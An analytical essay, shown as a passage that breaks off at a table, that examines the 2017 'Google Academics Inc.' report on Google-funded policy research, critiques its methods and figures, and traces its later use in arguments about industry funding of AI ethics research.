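# "Google Academics Inc." (2017) and the question of AI companies paying for research on AI policy and safety

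## What did the report claim, and how did it count?

On July 11, 2017, the Google Transparency Project, a research initiative based in Washington, published *Google Academics Inc.*, a report on Google's funding of academic writing on law and public policy. The report listed 329 papers from 2005 to 2017 that it said Google had "in some way funded". It claimed that two thirds of the papers did not mention the funding, that more of them appeared when regulators threatened the company, and that funded authors cited one another until their work looked like a broad independent literature. It also compared Google's practice to the tobacco industry's. The report later became a reference point for people who worry about AI companies paying for research on AI policy and safety.

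The Project belonged to the Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit watchdog that Anne Weismann and Louis Mayberg founded in 2015. The Campaign launched it in April 2016 as an online resource on Google's influence over government and public policy (Campaign for Accountability, 2016). According to its *About Us* page, the Project now covers all the major technology platforms, hence its new name, the Tech Transparency Project. The Campaign did not disclose its donors, though Fortune (2016) reported that Oracle, a Google rival, had acknowledged funding the work.

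Government policy mattered a lot to Google in those years. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, investigated whether Google favored its own services in search results and demoted rivals. It closed the inquiry in January 2013, and its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding Google's Search Practices* (2013) concluded that Google's changes could plausibly count as improvements to its product. But European regulators fined Google €2.42 billion two weeks before the report came out, as the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017) announced. They had opened a formal inquiry in November 2010 and brought charges in April 2015 and July 2016, according to IBTimes UK's *Google hit with record $2.7 billion fine over shopping search monopoly*.

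On copyright, Google fought anti-piracy bills in Congress and lawsuits over scanned books and YouTube videos. On privacy, it opposed a 2010 FTC staff proposal to let people opt out of online tracking. In 2014, the European Court of Justice ruled that Google must consider requests to remove personal information from search results.

### What counted as funding

The Project listed papers that Google had "in some way funded", and it defined that phrase broadly. It counted a paper as directly funded if Google had given money to one of its authors, for that paper or for anything earlier. It counted a paper as indirectly funded if Google had given money to a group or institution that an author worked for or was affiliated with. One such author was enough to include a paper, and there was no time limit on the funding. The database named that author, and sharing a paper with them did not make a co-author's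 other work count as funded.

The Tech Transparency Project explained why it counted this way in *Google Academics Inc. Update*, published three days after the report. It argued that a scholar whom Google had paid for five papers on a subject could be influenced on the sixth, and might hope for more money. It also argued that leaving out payments to institutions would let companies easily avoid disclosure by paying a professor's employer instead of the professor.

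Two kinds of money don't fit these definitions neatly. The first is the Google Policy Fellowship, a small stipend for students who work at a policy group. The Project used Google's fellowship page when it compiled its list of people with direct support, but in the *Update* it treated the fellowships as indirect funding. The second is the cy pres award, class-action settlement money that a court directs to a third party, such as a law school clinic. The Project counted these awards as Google funding for the recipients.

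A law professor might accept a Google research award in 2011 and then, in 2015, publish an article on privacy, unrelated to the award, with a colleague who has never received money from Google. Under the Project's rules, the article would still count as directly funded, and also as undisclosed unless it mentioned Google. There is a reasonable case for telling readers about the 2011 award, but it would be wrong to say that Google paid for the article. The Project and its parent, the Campaign for Accountability, did describe papers that way. In the Campaign's *New Report Reveals Google's Extensive Financial Support for Academia* (2017), its director, Daniel Stevens, spoke of "more than 325 academic papers paid for by the company".

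Google complained in *Responding to the "Campaign for Accountability" report on academic research* that the definition was too broad. A narrower count from the same data is much smaller. *Paying Professors*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Mullins and Nicas (2017), found roughly 100 policy papers that Google had funded since 2009, plus about 100 more whose authors had financing from think tanks or research centers that Google and other technology firms supported.

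The Project left out technical work on subjects such as algorithms and networks unless it also dealt with policy, so its list excluded most of the research that Google supports. The Campaign for Accountability's *Google Transparency Project Releases Database of 3,000 Grants Awarded to Academic Researchers*, from December 2019, covers that larger body of grants.

### How the Project found the papers

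The Project first looked informally through conference proceedings on subjects that mattered to Google and through the CVs of authors with known ties to the company. It then ran three structured searches on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work.

1. The first search started from people. The Project took the names of award recipients from Google's own disclosure pages and searched for each name together with policy terms such as "antitrust", "net neutrality", "copyright infringement", "data security" and "taxation". It kept only papers from after the year of the author's first Google award.
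2. The second started from acknowledgements. The Project combined the same policy terms with phrases such as "grant from Google", "Google fellowship" and "thanks to Google".
3. The third went back to authors. The Project took everyone it had found through the second search and the informal inquiries, and looked for their other papers on the same policy subjects. It wanted authors who had acknowledged Google in one place and not in another. Again a paper had to postdate the author's first known Google money.

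An analyst then checked the results by hand. For the first and third searches, the analyst confirmed that each paper concerned a policy matter of interest to Google and recorded whether it acknowledged Google's support. The analyst also confirmed that the author was the right person in the first search and checked the date in the third. For the second search, the analyst confirmed that the phrase was an acknowledgement, since "thanks to Google" can mean many things.

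This is a sensible way to build a list of leads but a poor way to estimate a rate of disclosure. The second search could find only papers that disclose their funding, and the third was designed to find papers that don't. The final percentage therefore depends partly on how many papers came from each search, which the Project did not publish. It did say that the dataset was "by no means comprehensive".

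The number of indirectly funded papers is a poor measure of how common indirect funding was, because none of the three searches starts from funded institutions. Google has given money to Stanford, Berkeley, George Mason and many other universities, and including papers by everyone they employ would produce a list far longer than 150 papers. The indirect entries must therefore have come from the informal inquiries, the fellowship lists or authors the Project was already looking at.

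The analyst's checks also did not cover a paper's conclusions. The Project wrote that it included papers whether or not they helped Google, and that "the overwhelming majority" tended to support the company's positions. That may well be right, but the Project gave no figure for this claim, and its published method has no rule for deciding whether a paper supported Google's positions.

### The disclosure table

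The main result is a table of four cells, given here with rows and columns exchanged but with the figures that the Project printed.

| | Mentions Google's money | Does not mention it | Printed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct funding | 94 | 85 | 179 |
| Indirect funding | 29 | 131 | 150 |
| All papers | 113 | 216 | 329 |

The table contains a mistake. The two indirect cells add up to 160 and the column of papers that mention the money adds up to 123, but the totals given are 150 and 113. Both sums are ten too high, and both include the cell that reads 29. If the 29 is a misprint for 19, every row and column adds up. Keeping the 29 would mean changing at least three other numbers, and the headline share of undisclosed papers would no longer be 66%. The correct figure is therefore almost certainly 19, which gives the following rates.

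| | Papers | Not acknowledged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct funding | 179 | 85 | 47% |
| Indirect funding | 150 | 131 | 87% |
| All | 329 | 216 | 66% |

The 47% does not appear in the report's summary. Instead, the Project wrote that authors failed to disclose "even when they were directly funded by Google" in 26% of cases. That figure is 85 divided by all 329 papers, though most readers will take it as a share of the directly funded papers. Solon (2017), in *Google spends millions on academic research to influence opinion, says watchdog*, told readers of the Guardian that authors had not disclosed in 26% of the directly funded cases, and IFLScience made the same reading. The Project's slip hurt its own argument, because nearly half of the papers with a directly funded author did not mention Google, which is a stronger finding than the one the newspapers reported.

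The headline figure has the opposite weakness. Of the 216 papers without an acknowledgement, 131 (about 61%) involve indirect funding. Counting only direct funding would have changed the headline from "two thirds" to "just under half".

It is also unclear whether those 131 papers *should* have mentioned Google, because the Project itself found no single standard for disclosure. Some authors listed Google grants on a CV or a university page, others in a footnote, and some told reporters that they only had to disclose money earmarked for that particular paper. The analyst looked for an acknowledgement in the paper, so a grant listed only on a public CV did not count as disclosed. The result could also depend on which version the analyst checked, since the *Update* says that some final versions carried a disclosure that earlier online drafts lacked.

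The strictest proposal in the report comes from Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, and his co-authors. In 2016 they asked their colleagues to disclose three things: money that contributed to a paper, any other funding or paid work relevant to its subject, and the funders of any institution they direct. The third requirement does not cover a professor who only works at a Google-funded center. The Project later described the proposal more broadly, as covering indirect payments to universities, and under that reading more of the 131 would have needed a disclosure. Under either reading, failing to disclose an employer's donor looks less serious than failing to disclose one's own grant.

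The total varies slightly between versions. The current web version, the Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc.*, gives 330 papers and 65% without disclosure, but its method section still gives 329, as does the page for Campaign for Accountability's *Google Academics, Inc.* (2017). The larger total dates back to at least the week after publication, when Ponsford quoted it in *Transparency Project declines to reveal who funded its research into Google grants*, in the trade paper Press Gazette. One extra paper with an acknowledgement would be enough to change both the total and the percentage, since 216 of 330 rounds to 65%. The Project also removed and recoded a few entries after authors complained, so no version of the table is exact, but corrections of that size barely change the percentages.

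### The citation network

To measure the papers' reach, the Project opened the "cited by" link for each one on Google Scholar and collected the works listed there. It dropped those in non-Latin alphabets, which it could not check. It counted nearly 6,000 citations from more than 4,700 articles. The Project concluded that funded authors had built an "echo chamber". It said the "principal reason" that even self-published papers drew so many citations was that other funded authors kept citing them.

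The report's own numbers do not fit that explanation. Of the 329 funded papers, 119 cited at least one other paper on the list, while more than 4,600 of the citing articles had no known Google funding. Funded papers therefore made up about 2.5% of the citing articles.

That comparison counts articles, but a single funded paper might cite many others, so it helps to count citations too. Each of the 4,600 unfunded articles contains at least one citation. The Project also reported that 783 of them cited more than one funded paper, which adds at least another 783. So at least 5,383 of the nearly 6,000 citations, or about nine in ten, came from unfunded articles, leaving at most about 600 from funded ones.

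A weaker version of the claim could still be true. The Project suggested that citations within the group encouraged outsiders to cite the same papers, and a few early citations might have that effect. To test that, one would need to know which citations came first and whether papers with early citations from funded authors were later cited more than papers without them, but the Project reported neither.

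The 119 is also less striking than it sounds. People who write about the same narrow subject cite each other and themselves. The third search deliberately gathered several papers by the same author, and the Project described no step for removing self-citations. Its most vivid example is the economist Alessandro Acquisti, who cited 13 other funded papers in "The Economics of Privacy", but that is a survey article, and survey articles cite widely. The report also lacks a comparison group of similar papers by researchers without Google money. If a third of those also cited one another, the network would show only that the field is small.

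The graphic of the network may have misled some readers. The whole network was too large to show interactively, so the web version shows only the funded papers and the unfunded papers that cite more than one of them. It omits roughly 3,800 articles that have a single link and would make the network look loose.

The Project's remarks on quality also need a comparison with unfunded work. It complained that many of the papers had not been peer reviewed, or vetted by other experts before publication, and that some had appeared only on the Social Science Research Network, where anyone can upload a manuscript. But it acknowledged that students choose the articles at most American law journals. We would therefore expect legal scholarship to lack peer review whoever funded it, and the lack would distinguish the funded papers only if it was more common among them than among unfunded ones.

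### Papers and regulatory threats

The Project also inferred from the papers' timing that Google commissioned scholarship when it needed it. Antitrust was the largest subject on the list, with 113 papers, and at least 50 of them appeared between 2011 and 2013, while the FTC was investigating Google. That is about 17 a year, against roughly six a year over the rest of the period. Antitrust papers peaked in 2012, fell after the FTC closed its case, and rose again in 2015, the year of the first European charges. Papers on copyright surged in 2012, during the fight over the anti-piracy bills, and peaked a year later.

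We would expect this pattern if that story were true, but also if Google's money had made no difference, because a major investigation gives every antitrust scholar something to write about. When the FTC closed its inquiry, it said it had considered "many white papers" and other submissions from industry, consumer organizations and others, so Google's side was not the only one producing them.

Separating the two explanations requires the total number of papers on the subject each year. Suppose, to use invented figures, that funded papers on search and antitrust rose from 5 to 20 a year while the total rose from 50 to 200. The funded share stays at 10%, and the rise reflects scholars following the news. If the total rose only from 50 to 80, the funded share climbs to 25%, and something about the funding needs explaining. The Project published only the number of funded papers.

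Two slower trends complicate the yearly counts. In *Big Tech and research funding*, a master's thesis on more than 130,000 papers of all kinds with ties to large technology companies, Ahmadov (2022) found that acknowledgements of the companies' support become conspicuous only after 2005, when the Project's period begins. That alone would produce some growth in funded policy papers. The Project's rule on dates adds to this growth. Once an author has taken Google money, every later policy paper is eligible, so the pool of eligible authors can only grow. Neither trend explains the drop after 2013. The drop looks like a response to events, but it is unclear whether Google or the scholars were responding.

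Publication dates are only a rough guide to when Google funded research. A law review article can take a year or more to appear, and under the Project's rules the money behind a 2012 paper might date from 2008. The Project wrote that Google "began to fund a barrage" of antitrust studies in 2011, but it had counted papers by year of publication. Comparing the dates and subjects of grants with the dates of the investigations would be a much better test of the claim.

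## Which parts of the report hold up?

Academics began checking the list as soon as it came out, and three days later the Tech Transparency Project replied to 14 of them by name. Some complaints exposed factual errors. Others disputed what should count as funding, which more careful checking would not have settled.

### Errors of fact

The Project admitted four errors. Dan Pemstein, of North Dakota State University, acknowledged Google's money in his paper, but the Project recorded that he had not. It made the same mistake with a paper by Nicolo Zingales. It also listed a paper that Zingales published before his Google fellowship began, and it treated a fellowship that James Losey held in 2014 as funding for a paper from 2011. The Project removed the early Zingales paper but kept Losey's, because his co-author Victor Pickard had held a Google fellowship in 2008.

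The case of Annemarie Bridy, a law professor at the University of Idaho, is less clear. She was an affiliate scholar at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, which takes Google money, but the center paid her nothing. The Project removed her two papers, saying the database was about funding. But its published definition covered people merely affiliated with a funded group, so the Project had followed its rule when it included her papers and then dropped the rule in her case. It did not say whether it then looked for other unpaid affiliates.

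In all, the Project removed three of the 329 papers from its list and moved two from undisclosed to disclosed. That is a low rate, but it includes only mistakes that authors noticed and reported within three days. Most authors also had little reason to report a mistake in their favor, though Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, pointed out that the Project had missed Google's support for the privacy center he helped direct. To get a proper error rate, someone would have to recheck a random sample of the papers.

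### Disputes over what counts

Aaron Perzanowski, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, objected that he had never received any money from Google. His papers were on the list because he wrote them with Jason Schultz, whose employers had taken Google money. The Project replied that the entries named Schultz as the funded author, which answers this narrow complaint.

Schultz's link to Google was less direct than the word "funded" suggests. Much of it was a $1.2 million cy pres award to two organizations where he had worked, a Berkeley law clinic and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. *Academics on Google's payroll?* (Bridy and Perzanowski, 2017) stressed that courts had directed such money to the clinics. The Project regarded the awards as another way for Google to support groups that agree with it. Both descriptions can be true, since a judge approves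 the recipients but the parties to a settlement usually propose them.

One of the joint papers may also have come out before the award. The Project conceded that Perzanowski might be partly right about this, then pointed to at least $25,000 that Google had given Schultz's employer in 2010. If the Project can substitute one payment for another this easily, almost anyone who has worked at a well-connected clinic will count as indirectly funded.

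The fellowships are the weakest entries. Casey Fiesler and Sarah T. Roberts had held Google Policy Fellowships as students and published the listed papers several years later. For Pickard the gap was three years. The Project said it had debated whether to include fellows, and included them because Google chooses promising students to influence their later work. Even if that is Google's motive, it is not evidence that a small stipend still affected what the fellows wrote years later.

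The hardest case is Barbara van Schewick, a Stanford law professor who wrote at least seven studies supporting net neutrality, which Google also favored. Her center had received $2 million from Google. Stanford answered that the law school's general budget covered her salary, research and travel, and that none of the center's money paid for her work. According to its website, as quoted by The Intercept in 2016, the center also did not allow corporate funding for work on net neutrality. The Project kept her on the list because "money is fungible," meaning that a dollar from Google in one budget frees a dollar in another.

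The center's own accounts give that argument some support. Jennifer Granick, its director of civil liberties, explained in The Stanford Daily's *Law School refutes accusation that it segregates Google funding from privacy research* that the center had other funds for consumer privacy in 2013, so it assigned Google's money to other projects. The center therefore gave up little by keeping Google's money out of privacy research, and it still benefited from the gift. But the argument applies to van Schewick only if the gift also relieved the law school's general budget, which the Project did not show. Even then, it would establish only that her employer benefited, which might be a reason to tell readers about the gift but isn't evidence that the gift influenced her.

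### Google's answer

Google called the report "highly misleading" and complained that the Project blamed it for any work supported by any organization it had ever joined or given to. That roughly describes the indirect category, but not the 179 papers listed because an author had received Google's money. Google added that the researchers it funds often disagree with it, and linked to three people on the list who had opposed it on antitrust, net neutrality and privacy. The Project had already acknowledged that some papers criticized Google, so three examples do not refute its claim about the majority.

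Google also wrote that it requires grantees to disclose its funding. But in some of the letters that Mullins and Nicas quoted in the Wall Street Journal, Google told recipients only that it would "appreciate" an acknowledgement in their publications. Other letters may have been stricter, and Google did say that it tightens its requirements when authors leave the funding out. Still, a strict requirement is hard to reconcile with Google telling recipients that the money was a gift without conditions.

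Paul Heald, a law professor at the University of Illinois, pitched Google an idea about copyright and received $18,830 for it. His 2012 paper did not mention the money. When the Journal asked, he called the omission "purely oversight" and "really bad". He also said that Google had set no conditions, and that he could have spent the money on a doughnut shop, though Google would never have paid him again.

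Google was still sometimes involved in research it funded with "unrestricted" grants. In July 2011 Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers, received $40,000 for research on copyright from a program run by Derek Slater, a public policy manager at Google. The grant letter, which the Google Transparency Project reproduced, described the money as unrestricted, but Google expected updates and planned annual reviews. Slater and Google's copyright counsel then helped Carrier write the questions for the interviews on which he based his paper. Carrier acknowledged the funding and their help.

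### Who paid for the report?

The Campaign for Accountability (2017) answered Google in a press release on the day of the report, accusing the company of pointing the finger at someone else and adding that "our work speaks for itself". It still did not name its donors. Oracle's support was already public, because Ken Glueck, a senior vice president there, had called the company "one of many" contributors the year before. Oracle was then fighting Google in court over copyright in the Java programming language. Roberts (2016) reported in *Oracle Is Funding a New Anti-Google Group* that Microsoft denied contributing and that the Campaign would not name its other contributors or explain why. The Intercept also named the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation as a funder.

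This secrecy is hard to defend by the Project's own standard. The Project wrote in its *Update* that academics with corporate funding for any purpose should disclose it "in the broadest possible way". It would have classed *Google Academics Inc.* as "not acknowledged" if a professor had written the paper and kept the funding secret in the same way.

But we can't use the donors' identity to tell whether an entry is true. Heald did take the money without disclosing it, and Pemstein's entry was wrong, no matter who paid for the report. Anyone can check such entries against the papers, CVs and grant lists.

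The donors matter more for choices that readers cannot easily check, such as which company to investigate and how widely to define funding. The Project claimed that Google was among the companies that had embraced the practice most enthusiastically, but it listed no other company's papers. Mullins and Nicas reported that Microsoft, Qualcomm, Verizon and AT&T had funded academics or papers on the other side of disputes with Google. A similar list for Oracle would have been useful.

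The Campaign also quoted selectively. When it reposted the opening of the article by Mullins and Nicas, it put an ellipsis after its own name. At that point, the version Dow Jones distributed says that the Campaign receives money from Google's rivals and that most of the papers Google funded had mentioned Google's support.

### What the Journal found

The Journal's emails and interviews are better evidence than the list. Its reporters used public-records requests to obtain thousands of pages of emails involving more than a dozen professors, and several of those professors confirmed the main facts on the record. The Journal's owner, News Corp, had complained to European regulators about Google's treatment of news articles. The reporters disclosed this conflict, and it doesn't cast much doubt on what people wrote in their emails or admitted about themselves.

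Mullins and Nicas found that Google had paid between $5,000 and $400,000 for research, and that some professors showed the company drafts before publication. A former employee and a former lobbyist told them that in some years Google's Washington office drew up wish lists of papers, with working titles, abstracts and budgets, then looked for willing authors. They put the total cost in the low millions of dollars. Deven Desai, whom Google hired in 2010 to find academics, said on the record that he spent more than $2 million on conferences and papers in two years, and that each paper's authors received $20,000 to $150,000.

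The Journal's count is less independent, because the reporters took it from the Project's database. Most of the roughly 100 directly funded papers in that count mentioned Google, while 47% of the directly funded papers in the Project's figures did not. But the Project also counted later papers by the same authors, and the Journal found that few professors disclosed the tie in later articles on the same or similar subjects. Jorge Contreras, a law professor at the University of Utah, acknowledged Google in the two patent papers it helped fund but not in his others. Carrier acknowledged it in the paper that the grant supported, but the Project found at least eight others in which he did not. Authors seem to have usually disclosed a grant in the paper it paid for but not in later ones.

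Some academics think a paper should name only the funders that paid for it. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon, told The Intercept that naming any other funder would be "nearly fraudulent", because it would mislead readers about how the research was done. He has a point about acknowledgements, but an author could keep those accurate and disclose other financial interests in a separate statement.

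The case of Daniel Sokol, a law professor at the University of Florida, shows the need for such a statement. In early 2016 he published a paper arguing that antitrust authorities had no reason to worry about how online companies use data. A footnote joked that with a sponsor, he and his co-author would be drinking Mai Tais in Hawaii. The paper may indeed have had no sponsor, but both authors worked at Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that represented Google, and Sokol had billed Google $5,000 for each of two online symposia on patents in 2013. For the first, a Google official had sent him a list of a dozen professors with a topic for each. Sokol told the Journal that he should have disclosed that Google sponsored the symposia. He had already disclosed that he consulted for Google, in a different paper six months after the joke.

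### How Google used the papers

Google's lobbying provides evidence that does not depend on the Project's definitions. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive until that year, gave written answers to the head of the Senate's antitrust subcommittee. To show that Google faced competition, he quoted David Balto, whom he introduced as a former policy director of the FTC. According to the Google Transparency Project, which linked to the documents, Schmidt did not mention that Google had paid for Balto's study.

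A year later, while the FTC was deciding whether to charge Google, the company's lawyers at Wilson Sonsini sent the agency's chairman an eight-page letter with Google-funded papers attached. The lawyers cited Einer Elhauge of Harvard without mentioning that Google had paid him. Elhauge had disclosed research funding from Google in a court brief three years earlier.

The chairman knew that the letter came from Google's lawyers and could discount it accordingly. But he could not know from the letter that some of the scholars it cited had also taken Google's money, which he would need to know to judge their independence. Even if their papers disclosed the funding, he would have had to open them to find out. We don't know whether any of this affected the FTC's decision to close the case.

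### Did the money change what scholars wrote?

The documents mostly suggest that Google looked for scholars who already agreed with it. They give less support to the report's most serious charge, that Google bought conclusions. Contreras told the Journal that Google did not pay professors to change their positions but picked "the right people", knowing in advance what they would say. Ryan Calo, who received one of the $400,000 awards while at Stanford, similarly said that Google officials found work that matched their existing position and then amplified it.

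The case of Daniel Crane, an antitrust scholar at the University of Michigan, comes close to a natural experiment. In July 2011 Google offered him a research grant for a paper on search neutrality, the idea that a search engine should not favor its own services. Crane replied that he preferred to work independently for the time being, but suggested they might revisit the offer once he had a draft. In November he sent Google the draft, which argued against search neutrality, and Google asked him to present it at conferences. He told the Journal that he had turned down the company's money.

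If Crane had accepted the grant, the Project would have listed one more funded paper on Google's side, and his conclusion would have looked bought, although he reached the same view without the money. We can't judge from one case how often this happens, and Crane had not ruled out taking money later. But his case shows why a list of funded papers that favor Google is weak evidence that funding changed them.

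Selection can still distort a debate. Imagine a field of 100 scholars in which 40 oppose action against Google and 60 support it, each writing one paper a year. Google funds 20 of the 40, and the grants let each of them write two papers instead of one. Nobody has changed their mind, but each side now writes 60 papers a year. A regulator who counted papers would conclude that the experts were evenly split.

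The Project could not show that money changed conclusions, because it had no comparison group of similar scholars without Google funding and no readers who classified every paper's position without knowing who had paid. Even a large difference between the two groups could arise because Google funded scholars who already agreed with it, so it would also help to compare each scholar's work before and after the first grant. The Project's data didn't allow that comparison, because its searches kept only papers from after the first known Google funding.

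The Journal's reporting contains hints of stronger influence. If Google wrote an abstract and then found an author for it, the conclusion came before the research. But the account of the wish lists comes from two unnamed sources, and Mullins and Nicas did not name a published paper that began on one. They also didn't report any passage that a professor changed at Google's request. When Contreras sent Google a draft, a company lawyer praised it and asked to discuss "a couple of things" by phone. Comparing such drafts with the published versions would be a good way to look for changed conclusions.

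### Money to an institution

A few weeks before the report came out, events at New America, a Washington think tank, had begun to test the Project's view that money to an employer matters. New America had received about $21 million from Google and Schmidt's family foundation. It housed Open Markets, a team led by Barry Lynn that studied monopolies and criticized Google. In late June 2017, Lynn's team published a statement applauding the European fine against the company. Schmidt, by then executive chairman of Google's parent company, complained to New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter. Days later, she told Lynn that his team had to leave.

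Lynn blamed Google. His colleague Sarah Miller, quoted in Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017), said Slaughter had told Lynn that Schmidt was ready to withdraw his funding from the whole institution. Google denied any threat and said its funding for 2017 was unchanged. We would expect unchanged funding if there had been no threat, but also if a threat had worked. Slaughter wrote to Lynn that Google's response had played no part in her decision, and New America's co-chair, Jonathan Soros, told staff the same, according to the Benton Institute's *New America Chair Says Google Didn’t Prompt Critic’s Ouster*.

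Slaughter's stated reason was that Lynn repeatedly failed to warn colleagues about work that affected them. Her emails from the year before help explain what she meant. Before an Open Markets conference in June 2016, she told Lynn to think how he was "imperiling funding for others" and mentioned that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google. She also asked him for talking points to use with Google's top lobbyist, and Lynn replied that his team did not normally alert companies to its events, according to The Intercept (2017), which reported both sides of the exchange. *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?* (Cohen, 2018) describes a recording of a staff meeting held after the break became public, in which Slaughter argued that basic courtesy required giving funders a "heads-up" about bad news.

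So the two accounts are closer than they first appear. Lynn's work affected his colleagues largely because it might annoy a donor they shared. The emails show that Google's money shaped how New America's president managed one of the company's critics, though they do not prove that Google demanded his removal. But in a letter quoted in Raicu's *A Debate About Google and Its Critics*, 25 current and former New America fellows criticized the think tank's response but said that no donor or manager had tried to influence their own work. Many of them may never have written anything that a donor would mind.

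The Project was therefore right that money can matter without reaching the researcher. Google's gifts did not soften Lynn's conclusions, but they may have led to his removal, and an institution that loses its critics will publish friendlier work even if nobody there changes their mind. This may apply less to universities. Cohen reported that New America had no endowment, that corporate money had grown from 5% of its revenue in 2014 to 12% in 2016, and that it had forecast an $11 million fall in net assets for 2017. Its president could also remove a whole team. A law professor like van Schewick, whose salary comes from the school's general budget, is much better protected, and the Project offered no sign that anyone had pressured her.

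## How has the report been used to question money for AI research?

In October 2020 the brothers Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla used some of the report's examples in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) to argue that technology companies' funding of research on AI ethics resembles the tobacco industry's funding of health research. They adapted the title from Project Whitecoat, a tobacco campaign to recruit friendly scientists. Mohamed was then a doctoral student in machine learning at the University of Toronto, and Moustafa was a graduate student at Harvard Medical School.

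The brothers used histories of the tobacco industry to identify four purposes that its funding of universities had served. They then looked for similar conduct by technology companies.

| Purpose | Tobacco companies | Technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| Look socially responsible | Set up a council to fund independent scientists; jurors in a 1990 trial saw a list of the universities it supported | Founded the Partnership on AI with nonprofits as members; publicized how many papers on responsible AI they had released |
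| Influence universities' events and decisions | Withheld money from a Toronto law conference after students there helped bring charges over a tobacco sale to a minor | Sponsored AI conferences; people with company ties helped organize nearly every ethics workshop at NeurIPS, the largest of them |
| Influence what scientists study | Refused to fund proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous | Gave grants to AI ethics professors; Google told its own researchers to "strike a positive tone" |
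| Find sympathetic academics | Looked for scientists who blamed lung cancer on other causes, such as keeping pet birds | Funded scholars whose work they could cite to officials |

The evidence is stronger for tobacco companies than for technology companies. Lawsuits in the 1990s forced tobacco companies to release internal documents that revealed their motives. The brothers had no comparable documents from technology companies, so they wrote that they "cannot prove" an intention to influence academia. They argued instead that funding distorts research whatever the funder intends, because researchers who need grants will choose questions that a funder is likely to support.

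That argument works for the third purpose but not for the fourth, because looking for sympathetic academics is deliberate. The Wall Street Journal's investigation had already published evidence of Google's intent, including Deven Desai's account of finding academics for the company. The brothers did not cite the investigation, though it would have supported their claim better than most of what they used.

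The instruction to "strike a positive tone" is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it went to Google's employees, and most people expect a company to have some control over what its employees publish. The brothers suggested that public relations staff might review grants to outside academics in a similar way, but they gave no example.

### The tobacco comparison

The Google Transparency Project had compared Google to the tobacco industry three years earlier, mostly by citing people at George Mason University in Virginia. Robert Tollison, an economist there, recruited academics to write opinion articles for the tobacco industry. Henry Manne, a former dean of the law school, held seminars for judges on tobacco litigation without disclosing that tobacco companies paid for them. The Project noted that George Mason also produced many papers supporting Google on antitrust. Manne's son Geoffrey,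 who had ties to the university, had written at least ten papers that favored Google and had disclosed Google's support in four of them.

A shared university and a family tie are weak evidence. It is fair to criticize Geoffrey Manne for the six papers without a disclosure, but his father's tobacco money does not strengthen that criticism.

Still, Tollison's network is a closer precedent for Google than the health research that the Abdallas emphasized. His economists wrote about cigarette taxes and smoking rules, which are policy questions, like antitrust. The health research concerned a factual question, whether smoking causes cancer. Tobacco companies privately accepted that it does and paid for work that made the question look open, so we can measure how far that work was from the truth. We have no established answer to compare research against when the question is whether the FTC should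 have charged Google or what makes an algorithm fair.

Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledged other limits. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and it is easier to attribute a death to smoking than to show that a recommendation algorithm damaged democracy. Researchers also can't simply avoid the companies, because they often need the companies' permission to study their systems.

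The brothers kept the comparison to tobacco partly for its effect on readers. Academics who saw early drafts had insisted that peer review would protect research from funders, and the brothers found that mentioning tobacco made readers more critical. They had a good answer on peer review: medicine had it too, and public health researchers did not consider it a solution. But they also wrote that they wanted to use readers' "negative gut reaction" to tobacco money. That reaction comes from decades of deaths and deception, and it can make readers more suspicious of AI funding without giving them any evidence about it.

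Drug trials are a better comparison. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) summarizes reviews of medical research which found that company-funded studies favored the sponsor more often than other studies did. Even when the methods were sound, selective publication and generous interpretation tilted the overall results. The reviews compared studies with and without company funding, but neither the Project nor the Abdallas had such a comparison group.

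### What the paper took from the report

The Abdallas cited the report for individual episodes, not for its count of 329 papers or its disclosure rates, so the problems with those figures don't affect their argument. One of those episodes, Eric Schmidt's use of a Google-funded study in his answers to Congress, is well documented.

Abdalla and Abdalla also drew on Google's response to the report, which pointed in part to Oracle's support for the Campaign for Accountability. They took this as agreement with "our view that industry funding warps research". That goes too far, because a company can distrust its rival's motives without admitting that its own grants change results. They also wrote that Google questioned the report "solely" because of Oracle's money, but Google had objected to the definition of funding too, and had named funded scholars who had opposed the company. They can still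 fairly ask that anyone who reads the report carefully because of Oracle's money read the papers Google funded with the same care.

The accusation in the third episode is the most serious and the least accurate. Joshua Wright, a law professor at George Mason, co-wrote papers arguing against an antitrust case. He suggested in them that Google's preference for its own products could be evidence of "intense competition", according to The Intercept's *From Google Payroll to Government and Back to Google Again* (2016). He disclosed Google's support in three papers but not in a fourth. President Obama then named him to the FTC. The Abdallas quoted a statement that Wright had criticized antitrust scrutiny of Google shortly before he joined the agency, "after which the FTC dropped their antitrust suit".

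Wright joined the FTC after, not before, it closed its investigation of Google's search results. The FTC, which had never filed a suit, closed the investigation on January 3, 2013. DW's *Google antitrust probe closed* (2013) reported that all five commissioners voted to close it. Wright took his oath on January 11, replacing J. Thomas Rosch, according to the FTC (2013). Rosch was still in office on the day of the decision and issued a separate statement on the patent part of the case, according to *FTC Closes Investigation into Google* (2013).

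Wright had also promised to stay out of enforcement decisions about Google for two years. The Google Transparency Project recorded that pledge in the report that the Abdallas cited. It wrote that Wright had been "in a position to aid Google", but never claimed that he had ended the case. If the two years ran from his oath, he was in that position for about seven months before he left the FTC on August 24, 2015 (Fortune, *Google loses its friend at FTC*, 2015). The Project named no decision from those months in which he helped the company. He later joined Wilson Sonsini, Google's outside law firm.

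Wright's career shows how a scholar with company funding can become one of five people who oversee the company. It also shows a safeguard that depends on people knowing about the money. Google's support for his research came up during his Senate confirmation, FTC lawyers reviewed it, and he made the pledge to allay concerns.

### The survey of AI ethics faculty

The paper's main new evidence was a survey of professors' funding as of 2020. Abdalla and Abdalla listed the tenure-track research faculty in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto, and searched their CVs and personal websites for grants or awards from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They counted professors as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020.

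| Group | Professors | Funding known | Company grant or award | Share of known | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
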